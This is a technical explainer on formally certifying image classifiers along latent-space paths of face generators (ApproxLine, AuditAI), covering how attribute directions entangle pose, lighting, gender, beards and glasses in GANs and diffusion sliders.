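The team ran the head-turn test on one face at 64×64 pixels with four autoencoders, two of them ordinary VAEs and two trained partly with discriminators. None of the 40 labels refers to pose, so ideally all 40 outputs keep their sign as the head turns. ApproxLine proved this for 32 of them "in the worst case", which seems to mean the weakest of the four autoencoders. Each computation took under 50 seconds, and the upper and lower bounds on each share differed by less than 0.000003. The attributes without a proof did change sign somewhere on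 the segment, so the missing proofs were not caused by loose boxes.

A single face is weak evidence of how often such proofs succeed. *Robustness Certification with Generative Models* (Mirman, Hägele and colleagues, 2021) presents a revised version of the verifier, called GenProve. According to Hanspal and Lomuscio, the published experiments proved 23.8% of the queries for the whole segment on a network with 64,000 activations. That figure isn't directly comparable with 32 out of 40, but it is probably a better guide to what a user should expect.

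Mirroring a portrait also changes more than pose. The hair parting and the light both switch sides. Someone facing a window on the left becomes someone facing a window on the right, so both ends of the segment show a brightly lit face. The classifier from the window example, which fails on faces that point towards the window but stay dark, could pass at both ends and everywhere between them. A claim about pose needs a view in which the head turns while the window stays where it is, and the segment may never include one. CelebA has no label for the direction of the light, so the 40 outputs can't reveal the problem either.

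The angle between the mirrored faces also depends on the photograph. The segment spans 60 degrees if the head is turned 30 degrees, but close to 0 degrees if the portrait is frontal. Stating the certificate in degrees therefore requires measuring the pose in the original photograph.

### Adding a moustache

Mirroring can't add a moustache, and few men pose with and without one under identical conditions. Instead, the team computed the far end of the segment from averages, following a method that Larsen and colleagues published in 2015. They used the codes of about 80,000 training images and subtracted one average from another:

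*m = (average code of faces with a moustache) − (average code of faces without one).*

The vector m is an attribute direction, and computing it requires only a yes-or-no label for each photograph. The segment runs from the code of one face to that code plus 2m, so it covers twice the average difference.

ApproxLine proved that 30 of the 40 attributes, including "bald" and "young", stay constant along this segment. Apart from the moustache, which is supposed to appear, at least nine attributes have no such proof. One is "no beard", which holds on between 83.522% and 83.528% of the segment. It's debatable whether this label should have stayed constant, because a man with a moustache and a shaved chin has no beard in the strict sense, but whoever labelled the photographs may have seen it differently.

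Some leakage into other attributes is likely because of how averages work. Suppose a face's code is the sum of a vector a if it has a moustache, a vector b if it is male, and random variation that averages to zero. If all the people with moustaches are men, their average code is a + b. If 40% of the others are men, the average for the others is 0.4b. The difference is

*m = (a + b) − 0.4b = a + 0.6b,*

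so moving by 2m adds 1.2b, more than the whole difference between women and men. A man's face might show little effect, because the push is towards "male", but a woman's face would probably change gender before the segment ends.

This is the correlation problem that Träuble and colleagues described, but here it affects the direction rather than the generator. Averaging over men only gives (a + b) − b = a, which removes the contribution of gender. Every other attribute correlated with moustaches, such as age or hair colour, must also be held fixed, and the groups shrink quickly with each one added.

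### A measurement of two networks at once

The 83.5% can be read as a certified measurement of entanglement. Unlike a disentanglement score, ApproxLine's bounds account for every point on the segment. If "no beard" failed on a thousandth of the segment, bounds this tight would show the failure.

These results cover one segment starting from one face, and they count a change only when the detector's output crosses zero. Hair could turn from black to very dark brown without affecting the result. The share also measures distance in latent space and doesn't show where on the segment the attribute fails. If "no beard" fails only at the end, the first 83.5% of the segment is certified, up to 1.67m. That includes m, the point where an average face would have gained its moustache. If the label changes back and forth near the start, there may be no useful certificate.

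The larger problem is that the verifier checks the detector's output on the generator's images, which combines the behaviour of the two networks. At least three different situations would give the same 83.5%:

| What the images show | What the detector does |
|---|---|
| A beard appears on the last 16.5% of the segment | Labels every image correctly |
| The chin stays bare throughout | Mistakes a heavy moustache for a beard on the last 16.5% |
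| A beard appears from the halfway point | Misses it until 83.5% of the way along |

In the first case, the moustache direction is entangled with beards and the detector is fine. In the second, the direction may be clean and the detector needs more training. In the third, both the direction and the detector are faulty. Tighter bounds wouldn't tell these cases apart, since the exact answer is the same in all three.

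The same goes for the attributes with proofs. The detector's output for "Young" may have stayed constant because the face didn't age, or because it aged and the detector missed it. As with a generator that can't produce a change of light, a high count is weak evidence unless the head visibly turns or the moustache appears.

The 2020 paper proposes using a trusted detector to check the generator, or a trusted generator to check the detector. If neither is trusted, the result only measures their agreement. To claim that a moustache direction does not change beards, we need a beard detector that is reliable on generated faces, including odd ones. The paper describes the detector's layers and training but gives no accuracy for it. Both networks were also trained on CelebA. If moustaches and beards usually occur together there, the decoder may draw them together and the detector may treat one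 as evidence for the other. The two would then agree because of this shared correlation, which is a bad reason to trust the result. A detector trained on other photographs would be safer.

Part of the ambiguity is easy to resolve. The verifier can locate the points where the output changes sign, at least on the pieces it kept as segments, so a person can look at the images just before and after each one. If a beard appears there, the generator added it. A person can't check the attributes whose output stayed constant in the same way, because a missed change could be anywhere on the segment.

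### Straight paths and what happens in the middle

Suppose the faces at the two ends of a segment are turned to −15 and 15 degrees. If every image along the segment shows a head and its angle changes continuously, the segment contains at least one face at each angle in that range. It may also contain angles outside the range, and the hair, age or lighting may change along the way.

Besides their warning about gender, Yuan and colleagues, who developed a rival method called GCert, warn that a segment meant to cover a 30-degree turn may include a face turned 90 degrees. The extra face doesn't invalidate a proof for the whole segment, but a counterexample found at that face isn't part of a 30-degree turn.

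Experiments by Hanspal and Lomuscio suggest that the worry about gender is realistic. In their 100 head-turn queries, a gender classifier classified images from generators of three sizes, and far fewer segments remained undecided with the two smaller generators than with the largest. The third column gives the FID score, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images, where lower is better.

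| Generator | Activations to verify | FID | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 5,000 | 219 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Medium | 27,000 | 107 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
| Largest | about 200,000 | 90 | 0 | 42 | 58 |

Each refuted segment contains a face that the classifier labels as the other gender. As with the beard, these numbers don't show whether the face changed or the classifier failed. The table also shows a conflict between realism and proof, since no segment was proved for the generator with the best images. Hanspal and Lomuscio used a general-purpose solver with a time limit, so ApproxLine might do better on the largest generator. But ApproxLine will also have more pieces to track when the generator is more detailed.

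Even if the generator is perfectly disentangled, a straight segment can change factors other than the intended one, because the factors may follow curved coordinates. Suppose a code has two coordinates, and its direction and distance from the origin give the head angle and the hair length. Two views at −60 and 60 degrees with hair length 1 have the codes (0.5, −0.87) and (0.5, 0.87). The straight segment between them passes through (0.5, 0), where the head faces forward but the hair is half as long. A pure turn follows a circular arc, which meets the segment only at its endpoints.

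A chain of short segments can follow the arc closely. With twelve segments of 10 degrees each, the hair length never falls below cos 5°, or 0.996. This adds fairly little work for a verifier such as ApproxLine, because its list can start with twelve segments as easily as with one. The running time depends mostly on how many ReLU boundaries the path crosses, and a slightly longer path should cross only slightly more. The verifier can also give each segment a weight of 1/12, which would make the result a share of the turn in degrees.

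The arc is hard to find. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far real intermediate views lie from a straight segment, using traffic signs, clothing and rendered objects whose pose they could control. They encoded the intermediate views and computed each code's distance from the segment between the two extreme ones, divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. For trained VAEs, these distances were mostly low compared with those in an untrained latent space. They were lower still for a path guided by a discriminator that separates real images from fake ones, though the verification results hardly changed. A low value on this scale can still be a considerable gap, since 0.3 in a space with 256 coordinates is a distance of 4.8. Because a segment has no thickness, the certificate almost certainly leaves out the codes of the real intermediate views.

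### Geodesics and their cost

A more general way to find a path is to look for the one along which the image changes least, which is called a geodesic. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, do this for StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3. They aim to explain classifiers by showing the smallest meaningful change that alters a decision, but the path matters just as much for certification. They place points z₀, z₁, …, z_T between two codes, keep the ends fixed, and move the others to minimize

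*the sum over i of ‖h(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − h(G(zᵢ))‖²,*

where h turns an image into the features by which they judge similarity. Their full version adds up several layers of features with different weights.

Of the four kinds of path compared, only those built with features from a classifier trained to resist adversarial changes to its input were smooth. Straight lines in the latent space Z produced artefacts halfway along, including warped shapes, deformed textures and animals of no clear class. Paths that used raw pixels as features had incoherent blends in the middle. Features from a standard image classifier gave better results, but the images still faded, the illumination shifted and the class sometimes jumped.

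The illumination shifts matter most here, because they show that a geodesic can change the lighting while changing something else. The evidence comes mainly from looking at example images, and many of the paths join different classes, such as a cat and a dog, which is harder than joining two views of one person. The straight lines were also in Z, so we can't conclude that straight lines in W are equally bad for a head turn.

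Even a smooth geodesic may change more than the head's angle. In the hair example, suppose that lengthening the hair by a small amount changes the image by that amount, and that turning the head through a small angle changes it by the angle (in radians) times the hair length, because long hair takes up more of the picture. The arc, which keeps the hair length fixed, then has a total change of 2.09. The shortest path is the straight segment, with a total change of 1.73, but the hair shrinks and grows back along it. Minimizing total change favours altering another factor whenever that reduces the total, so we would still have to measure the other factors along the path.

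A verifier would receive a geodesic as a list of points found by numerical search. The certificate would cover the straight segments between these points, but the search checks the features only at the points. Each pair of faces needs its own search, whereas a vector such as m can be used for every face. The path also depends on another trained network, h, which must be trusted too. StyleGAN2 multiplies its layer weights by numbers computed from the code, so it isn't piecewise linear, and ApproxLine's cutting step doesn't apply to it without changes.

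Yuan and colleagues keep the straight segment because it can be verified in polynomial time. They try to improve its direction by computing it from the generator's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small moves in latent space change the image.

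## How far other attributes move along a StyleGAN direction

The moustache direction came from averaging the codes of labelled photographs, which requires an encoder. StyleGAN has no encoder, so researchers label the faces it generates, or look for directions first and name them afterwards. AuditAI, a system that certifies classifiers over StyleGAN codes, relies on such directions. Several groups have measured which other attributes change along them, mostly with trained classifiers and in one case with half a million human ratings.

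### Four ways to find a direction

To find attribute directions in *InterFaceGAN*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020) generate 500,000 faces from random codes and use a network trained on CelebA to score each face for age, gender, smile and eyeglasses. The network also locates the eyes, nose and mouth, which show whether the head points left or right. For each attribute, they take the 10,000 faces with the highest scores and the 10,000 with the lowest, and train a linear classifier on 70% of those codes to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is a hyperplane, the set of codes z with n·z = 0, and the unit vector n perpendicular to it is the attribute direction. Adding a positive multiple of the age vector to a code makes the face look older.

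A hyperplane only roughly separates faces by attribute. *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing* (2019), the first version of this work, reports that for Progressive GAN, StyleGAN's predecessor, the boundaries correctly classified over 95% of held-out faces with extreme attribute scores. Over all faces, accuracy was 90.3% for pose and only 75.3% for age. Some of that error probably comes from the scoring network, which has to label a middle-aged face as either young or old.

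*GANSpace* (Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2020) uses no labels to find directions. It maps many random codes to W and applies principal component analysis, which gives the perpendicular directions along which the codes vary most. A user then names each direction after seeing how the face changes along it. SeFa, the method in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs* (2020), needs neither labels nor sampling. StyleGAN multiplies w by a fixed matrix A before each layer, so a step n in w changes the result by An. The unit steps that change the result most are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues, which can be computed from the weights alone.

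In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) study the numbers those matrices output, which they call style channels. A full-size StyleGAN2 has 9,088 of them, and 6,048 of these each scale one feature map, a grid of activations inside the generator. To find the channel for grey hair, they take example faces with grey hair and rank the channels by how far and how consistently the examples deviate from the average face. They then check the top 30 by eye. In their tests, 10 to 30 examples were often enough.

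| Method | Where the direction comes from | Who supplies the name |
|---|---|---|
| InterFaceGAN | boundary between high-scoring and low-scoring codes | the people who labelled CelebA, through a classifier |
| GANSpace | largest variation among codes in W | a user who watches the images |
| SeFa | the generator's weights | a user who watches the images |
| StyleSpace | channels in which the example faces are unusual | whoever picks the examples, then a check by eye |

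A user who names a direction by watching the images picks the most visible change and can easily miss smaller ones. Härkönen and colleagues acknowledge that their second-largest component for faces mixes head rotation with gender.

### What the classifiers measured

For each pair of attributes in Progressive GAN, Shen and colleagues compared the cosine of the angle between the two directions with the correlation between the two scores over the 500,000 generated faces. The cosine is 0 when the directions are perpendicular.

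| Pair | Cosine between directions | Correlation over generated faces |
|---|---|---|
| Age and gender | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Age and eyeglasses | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Gender and eyeglasses | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Pose and any of the other four | at most 0.06 in size | at most 0.02 in size |

The pose result is encouraging for anyone who wants to certify a head turn. But the test covered only five attributes, and light wasn't one of them, so it could not have found the fault in the window example. Shen and colleagues also saw skin colour change along StyleGAN's pose direction when they moved far through Z.

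In StyleGAN's other space, W, almost all the directions are perpendicular, but moving a face along one direction can still change other attributes. When Shen and colleagues moved 2,000 faces along the age direction in W and scored them again, the age score rose by 0.54 on average, gender by 0.03 and eyeglasses by 0.20. A face usually either has glasses or doesn't, so the 0.20 average may well mean that one face in five gained a pair and the rest didn't.

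How much other attributes change also depends on which attribute one edits. In Progressive GAN, moving along the age direction barely affected the eyeglasses score, but moving along the eyeglasses direction raised the age score a lot. The correlation between two attributes and the cosine between their directions are symmetric, so neither can predict this difference.

They measured identity change separately with a face recognition network, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1. In W, the pose edit scored 0.46, gender 0.40, age 0.28 and smile 0.21. The pose score is high partly because face recognition is less accurate on turned heads.

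To compare methods fairly, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman change the target attribute by the same amount in every face and measure how much the other attributes change. They call this measure Attribute Dependency. For grey hair, for example, they start with faces that have little of it and move each one along a direction until a grey-hair classifier's raw score has changed by a set amount. They then divide the change in each other attribute's score by that score's usual spread, and take the average or the largest result. On 3,000 faces, the single channels had lower average dependency than the InterFaceGAN and GANSpace directions for gender, grey hair and lipstick, at every strength they tried. The paper gives the values only as curves.

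They also computed DCI scores for the three spaces, using classifiers for 31 attributes. Disentanglement was 0.31 in Z, 0.54 in W and 0.75 for the style channels, where 1 is the maximum.

Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman's results give only limited evidence about pose. They found a clean single channel for 16 of 26 attributes and none for the other ten, which include "young", "chubby" and "high cheekbones". They never searched for a pose channel by example because pose isn't among CelebA's 40 labels. Their other search looked for channels that act on one region of the face, but turning the head moves the whole face. Shen and colleagues found that most of the pose change comes from StyleGAN's first two layers, where Wu and colleagues found hardly any localised channels. A single clean channel for pose therefore seems unlikely.

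The classifiers are the other weak point. A lipstick classifier trained on ordinary photographs may miss lipstick on a man because its training data contained few examples. If an edit makes a face more feminine, the lipstick score can rise even if the lips don't change colour. Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman noticed this problem and used changes in the raw score instead of the yes-or-no answer. They found that these changes track visible change better, but using them doesn't remove the bias.

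### Faces rated by people

In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020), Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues used paid raters instead of the classifiers. They generated 5,000 faces with StyleGAN2, and five people rated each face on eight scales: gender, age, skin colour, hair length, facial hair, makeup, smiling and how fake the picture looked. From these ratings they fitted a linear boundary for each attribute. They then generated 1,000 grids of eight faces, with two levels each of skin colour, hair length and gender, and had people rate those 8,000 images too. The 520,000 ratings cost 1.2 cents each, roughly $6,200 in total, and took about ten hours.

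The second round matters most because it records what the edits did. In one published grid, the generator was meant to draw a woman, but the raters saw a man. After the team removed images that looked fake or fell between two categories, 5,713 of the 8,000 were left.

The study used generated faces to find out why gender classifiers fail. On real portraits, the classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women, but skin colour and hair length are correlated in those portraits. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while hair length, age, facial hair and makeup had significant ones. A team that relied on the real portraits would have collected the wrong extra photographs, and a counterexample from an entangled region carries the same risk.

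Balakrishnan and colleagues had human ratings for every image, so they could treat the ratings as ground truth and use regression to adjust for remaining changes in other attributes. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied human checking of generated faces to face recognition. This approach doesn't carry over directly to certificates, because a latent segment contains infinitely many images and people can't rate them all.

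### Subtracting one direction from another

The standard correction is short. Suppose each attribute's score is linear in the code, so that

*s₁ = λ₁·(n₁·z) and s₂ = λ₂·(n₂·z),*

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants and n₁ and n₂ are unit vectors. A step v changes s₂ by λ₂·(n₂·v), so s₂ stays fixed exactly when n₂·v = 0. Take n₁ and subtract some multiple c of n₂. Then n₂·(n₁ − c·n₂) = n₁·n₂ − c, which is zero when c = n₁·n₂. The corrected direction is

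*v = n₁ − (n₁·n₂)·n₂.*

Of all directions that leave s₂ alone, this one changes s₁ fastest for its length.

In the window example, the unit vectors are (1, 0) for pose and (0.37, 0.93) for light. Their dot product is 0.37, so the formula gives (0.86, −0.34), which is 0.86 times (1, −0.4). This is the same corrected direction as before, but the 0.4 now follows from the light boundary, which was fitted to measurements, instead of being measured directly.

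With the correction, a step along v changes s₁ only √(1 − (n₁·n₂)²) times as much as a step of the same length along n₁. In Progressive GAN, the cosine between the age and gender directions is 0.49, so this factor is 0.87 and an edit has to go about 1.15 times as far to add the same number of years. If n₁ and n₂ were parallel, the correction would leave no direction to move along.

Correcting for several attributes at once is harder because their directions also overlap with each other. Suppose we want to age a face while fixing gender and eyeglasses. If we subtract 0.49 of the gender direction and 0.38 of the eyeglasses direction from the age direction, we remove their shared part twice, because the two have a cosine of 0.52. The result moves gender in the opposite direction, with a dot product of −0.20. Solving two equations together gives the right amounts, about 0.40 and 0.17. Shen and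 colleagues do this by subtracting the projection onto the plane that the fixed directions span. In their pictures, ageing a woman turns her into a man unless they apply the correction.

### What the subtraction leaves

The formula corrects only the attributes on the list and can make an unlisted one worse. The age and smile directions in Progressive GAN have a cosine of 0.04. Subtracting gender, which has a cosine of −0.10 with smile, raises the dot product to 0.04 + 0.49 × 0.10, or 0.09. That is still tiny, but a larger overlap would give a larger side effect. After collecting their ratings, Balakrishnan and colleagues found that turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, which weren't on their list.

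Curvature can also make other attributes move. If the window generator's light level is slightly curved, l = 0.4·z₁ + z₂ + 0.1·z₁², then the light at the point (t, −0.4t) along the corrected direction is 0.1·t². The slope is zero at the starting portrait, so measurements close to it would show little or no leak. But the light has moved by 0.1 at t = 1 and by 0.9 at t = 3. Shen and colleagues saw something similar in face images. Edits near a boundary worked well, but past a distance of about 5 the picture no longer showed the same person. Random codes almost never lie that far from the boundary, but a long segment can reach that distance.

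A single direction also has different effects on different faces. Härkönen and colleagues found a "wrinkles" edit that ages adults but does almost nothing to a child, and a lipstick edit that has little or no effect on men. A certificate of "robustness to wrinkles" for a child's portrait would be nearly meaningless, because the certified images would have almost no added wrinkles.

Balakrishnan and colleagues found that lengthening a man's hair often adds a beard, even though they had corrected for a list of attributes that included facial hair. One simple explanation could be that the effect exists only in some faces. Suppose longer hair adds 0.2 of a beard to men and none to women. A correction fitted to the average face subtracts 0.1 from everyone, which leaves men with 0.1 of a beard and moves women 0.1 in the opposite direction.

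In W the formula often subtracts almost nothing. According to *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, glasses still appear when age is edited because StyleGAN learned an age direction that already includes glasses, yet is perpendicular to the eyeglasses direction. This can happen only if the scores aren't linear. Suppose the generator draws glasses when either w₂ exceeds 1 or w₁, which controls age, exceeds 2. If most faces with glasses have them because of w₂, the fitted eyeglasses boundary depends almost only on w₂, so the dot product of its normal with the age direction is close to zero. The correction then changes almost nothing, and glasses still appear when w₁ exceeds 2.

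A cosine near zero between two directions in W, StyleGAN's intermediate space, is weak evidence that the attributes are independent. Scoring the edited images is a better test, even with imperfect classifiers. Some directions in W are not perpendicular to begin with. Balakrishnan and colleagues worked in W, and shortening the hair made faces more masculine until they applied the correction.

### The photographs and the geometry

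Part of the entanglement comes from the training photographs. In Progressive GAN's training set, older men wear glasses more often than other people do, and the correlations between attributes in the faces the model generates are very close to those in the real ones. Smile and gender are uncorrelated in that set but correlated in the Flickr photographs used to train StyleGAN. Härkönen and colleagues saw the same effect with cars and dogs. Making a car sportier also puts it on an open road, probably because advertisements show sporty cars there, and turning a dog often opens its mouth.

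The rest comes from how the generator arranges its codes. The clearest evidence is the DCI scores, which are 0.31 for Z, 0.54 for W and 0.75 for the style channels. All three describe the same images, made by the same generator trained on the same photographs. Any correlation between age and glasses is therefore identical in all three, and the difference in scores must come from geometry. The identifiability theorem implies that a generator can be entangled in this way even if its training photographs are perfectly balanced.

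If the geometry causes other attributes to change, a better direction or a better space may be enough to fix it. Härkönen and colleagues applied a component that mixed rotation and gender to only the first three layers of StyleGAN2, which gave a fairly pure rotation. The region is still a range of one number, so this fix adds almost no work for the verifier.

If the training photographs cause the entanglement, a corrected direction leads to combinations that were rare or absent in training, like the dark faces turned towards the window, and new photographs would help more than further changes to the direction. A training set can also leave out a factor entirely. StyleGAN2's face model was trained only on aligned faces, and GANSpace found no direction that shifts a face sideways, so a certificate for shifted faces would need another generator.

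It isn't always clear whether an unwanted change comes from the training photographs or from the method used to find the direction. Balakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the beards come from long-haired men in the photographs, but they allow that their own method may have added them. One could generate a large random sample and count the long-haired men without beards. If there are plenty, the generator can produce them and a better direction probably exists.

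### Are newer generators less entangled?

These measurements date from 2020, and image generation has since moved largely to diffusion models. Users usually control attributes in these models with a slider, a small trained change to the model's weights that they scale with a coefficient. The best-known method, Concept Sliders, learns each change from a pair of opposing prompts or from paired images.

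Zhu, Duarte and colleagues (2025), in *CompSlider*, tested sliders for age and four emotions on 300 prompts. Their entanglement score, where lower is better, was 27.22% for Concept Sliders and 14.04% for their own method, which trains on random combinations of attributes so that the model can't rely on the common ones. They blame the entanglement on attributes that occur together in the training images, the same cause as for the glasses on older men. With separately trained sliders, the order also matters. Applying smile before age gives a young person with a closed smile, while the reverse order gives an open one.

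In *Measured Sliders*, Chen, Wei and Yin (2026) define attributes as formulas on the pixels instead of using classifiers. Lighting direction, for example, is the average brightness of the right half of the picture minus that of the left half. They moved each lighting slider through five levels on 553 prompts with the diffusion model SDXL. In the table below, "effect" is how far the lighting measurement moved, as a share of its natural range across images. "Drift" is the largest such movement among brightness, saturation, warmth, contrast and tint. One of the methods compared, *FreeSliders* (2025), needs no training.

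| Lighting slider on SDXL | Effect | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| Concept Sliders | 0.039 | 0.085 |
| FreeSliders | 0.026 | 0.053 |
| Measured Sliders | 0.153 | 0.087 |

The Concept Sliders version moves something else more than twice as far as it moves the light. The new method is much better, but its drift is still more than half its effect. It also has an advantage because it trains on the measurements used in the test. On FLUX.1, a newer diffusion model, the effect of FreeSliders was about three times its drift, compared with half its drift on SDXL. That might mean FLUX.1 is less entangled, but Chen and colleagues warn against comparing the two models' numbers, and the pictures as a whole also changed much more on FLUX.1.

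Other recent tests are less strict. *ELROND* (2026) had a vision-language model compare 300 pairs of images, and it picked the intended attribute as the main change in over 96% of them. A pair could pass even if the face became slightly brighter as it aged. *Exploring the latent space of diffusion models directly through singular value decomposition* (2025) scores its directions in Stable Diffusion by how well the image matches the text and by overall image quality and similarity. These scores don't isolate changes in any other attribute. *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion* (2025) found that attributes people distinguish become more entangled between the prompt and the model's output features.

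There is little newer evidence on StyleGAN itself. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) describes many GANSpace directions as still entangled, but as a reason for using sliders on a FLUX model instead, not as a measured result. *RA-ClipScore* (2026) compares 50,000 generated faces each from StyleGAN2, StyleGAN3 and a diffusion model with 50,000 real ones on 20 attributes. StyleGAN2 did best on most measures and the diffusion model worst, partly because of bald heads. The test doesn't move along any latent direction; it scores how well the generated faces match the photographs, so a generator that puts glasses on older faces as often as the photographs do would score well.

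Nobody seems to have run InterFaceGAN's re-scoring or Attribute Dependency on both StyleGAN2 and a current diffusion model under the same conditions. The claim that newer generators are less entangled is therefore untested, and the slider results give no strong reason to believe it. Generated images have clearly become more realistic, but an age edit that also adds glasses is as entangled in a realistic image as in a blurry one.

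### From an average to every point in a box

All of these numbers are averages, and an average can hide a jump within a narrow range that a verifier has to cover, as the example of the light showed. *SliderEdit++* (2026) has one of the more careful definitions. It moves one slider through its range with the others fixed, and records how far each image's score for another attribute lies from the mean of the sequence. It then averages these distances over all images, sequences and pairs of sliders, so a jump in a single image barely changes the result.

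The averages also cover many faces, whereas a certificate usually concerns one. If the age direction adds glasses to one face in five, the average change is 0.20, but no single face changes by that amount. As far as glasses go, "robust to ageing" could fairly describe the region for four of the faces but would be wrong for the fifth, and the average doesn't show which face that is.

The first improvement is to sample from the certified region itself. Suppose someone draws 3,000 random codes from the box around one portrait, measures the light in each image, and finds that it never drifts by more than the tolerance. If a share q of the box broke the tolerance, the chance of missing it every time would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 0.001. So with 95% confidence, at least 99.9% of the box keeps the light within the tolerance, provided the light measurement is right. A team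 can report this result next to a proof, but the light could still drift further in up to 0.1% of the box, and a program that searches for the worst case may well find that part.

Sampling is much better at showing that a region fails independence than at showing that it satisfies it. A single image with clearly changed light is enough to show failure, and a large average leak is a good reason to discard a direction before running hours of verification. The measurements also help in choosing what to subtract and how wide a box must be in the leaking attribute to contain the pure turns. That width should be based on the largest leak found, plus a margin, because a box sized to the average would leave out the faces with the largest leaks.

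A verifier could bound how much some attributes change over the whole region, without sampling. Chen and colleagues' lighting formula is a weighted sum of pixel values with fixed weights, so it can be added to the generator as one more linear layer. Warmth (red minus blue) and tint are also linear. A verifier could use a trained light estimator instead, but the result would then depend on the estimator's accuracy. Chen and colleagues built the formulas to train sliders, and nobody appears to have used them for verification.

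The pixel formulas are crude, though. If a dark-haired head turns left under a fixed lamp, the left half of the picture may get darker, which changes the formula's value for lighting even though the lighting is the same. The formulas would work better for a smile or glasses, where the head stays still. Age and gender have no pixel formula, so a bound on them has to use a classifier, and any association the classifier has learned, such as between lipstick and gender, affects the bound.

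## AuditAI: pose, expression, cloud and brightness tests on StyleGAN codes

To certify classifiers, Homanga Bharadhwaj and four colleagues used the kind of directions that Shen and colleagues had built for editing pictures. They presented *Auditing AI models for Verified Deployment under Semantic Specifications* at a 2021 workshop on socially responsible machine learning. Their system, AuditAI, tests a classifier on one named factor at a time, and they intend the results for whoever decides where to use the classifier.

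### Unit tests and the specification sheet

In AuditAI, a designer trains a model. An auditor draws up a list of requirements, checks the model against each, and returns it to the designer if it fails. The end user receives the model with a specification sheet, which gives the range that the auditor verified for each factor. A blog post for Nvidia, where the work was done, compares this to the safety ratings that car buyers consult. A requirement might be that a face classifier stays over 95% accurate while the head is within d degrees of the camera. Each check is called a unit test, after the small automatic tests that programmers run on single pieces of a program.

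Their example is a classifier f that looks for eyeglasses. Its score is positive for a bare face and zero or negative for a face with glasses. If e(x) is the angle of the head in image x, and x₀ is the same face without the rotation, the pose test is

*−f(x)·f(x₀) ≤ 0 for all x with |e(x)| < 30°.*

The left side is positive only when the two scores have opposite signs, so the condition holds if turning the head never changes the answer.

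A user would want a guarantee that holds over a range of poses, but proving it takes an encoder that measures pose in degrees and a generator that can render the same face at any angle. Bharadhwaj and colleagues considered sending bounds through such a generator and then through f. They changed the classifier instead, because no existing generator is good enough and the bounds on the images would be so loose that the provable range might shrink to something like one degree, which is too small to be useful.

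### A classifier built on the generator's encoder

AuditAI's classifier consists of an encoder e, which turns the photograph into a latent code z, and a small network f_d, which turns z into a label. The generator makes its images from the same codes, so the verifier can start at z instead of the pixels and bound only f_d. This network has five fully connected layers with ReLU units.

For faces and for towers, the team trained a StyleGAN and then obtained an encoder by GAN inversion, which finds the code from which the generator best redraws a given photograph. They trained f_d on top, which took about seven hours on one graphics card for each setting. For a photograph with code z₀ = e(x), the region for factor i is

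*S = { z : |zᵢ − z₀,ᵢ| ≤ ε, with every other coordinate as in z₀ }.*

If several coordinates together stand for the factor, the interval becomes a ball of radius ε in those coordinates.

The training minimizes a sum of three losses, *L_task + γ·L_spec + δ·L_gen*, where γ and δ are weights. L_task is the ordinary classification loss. L_gen is the generator's loss, which keeps the codes tied to realistic images. L_spec is the classification loss on the worst scores that the bounds allow. Suppose that over the box the score for "glasses" lies between 1.2 and 3.0 and the score for "no glasses" lies between −1.0 and 0.8. Even in the worst case, "glasses" scores higher, 1.2 against 0.8, so a face with glasses passes. If the upper bound on "no glasses" were 1.5, verification would fail, even if no single code in the box produced both extremes. Lowering L_spec pushes the two ranges apart.

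The blog post says AuditAI can prove whether the requirement is true or false. The paper's appendix is more accurate because it acknowledges that a classifier can meet the requirement and still fail the test if the upper bound is loose. AuditAI computes its bounds with CROWN-IBP, a mixture of interval and linear bound propagation that takes fairly little compute, so some of the failures below may be due to the bounds and not the classifier.

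### Verified error for faces and towers

The face classifier detects eyeglasses, and its tests vary pose and expression. The tower classifier detects green vegetation, and its tests vary clouds and brightness. The table gives the verified error, which is the share of held-out test images for which the method could not prove that the classifier gives the correct label over the whole box.

| Test | ε = 0.5 (25%) | ε = 1.0 (50%) | ε = 1.5 (75%) | ε = 2.0 (100%) | ε = 3.0 (150%) |
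|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, pose | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Faces, expression | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Towers, clouds | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Towers, brightness | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.54 |

The percentages compare ε with a "nominal" value of 2.0, a reference size for the latent code. They don't measure angles, so 100% doesn't mean a full turn of the head. Bharadhwaj and colleagues misstate one of these percentages when they write that the verified error is up to 20% for variations over 50% larger than nominal. The 0.20 for pose applies to a range half the nominal value. At 150% of nominal, the pose error is 0.53.

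Finding the angle would require measuring the generated faces. *An Assessment of GANs for Identity-related Applications* (2020) describes such a measurement for Progressive GAN and InterFaceGAN's pose direction. The experimenters had to multiply their latent distances by 0.15 to get the same spread of head angles as another face generator. They could not have known this from the number 1.0 alone. For the same reason, we can't tell from the table whether the eyeglasses classifier handles smiles better than turned heads, although 0.13 looks better than 0.20.

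With two classes, a classifier that always names the more common one has a verified error of at most 0.5 at any range, because its answer never changes. Four of the five-layer networks in the last column have errors above 0.5. The 0.20 error may also be no better than a constant answer, since always answering "no glasses" would score 0.20 if one face in five wears glasses. Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't give the share of faces with glasses, and they describe the 70,000 face photographs as unlabelled without explaining where the eyeglasses labels came from.

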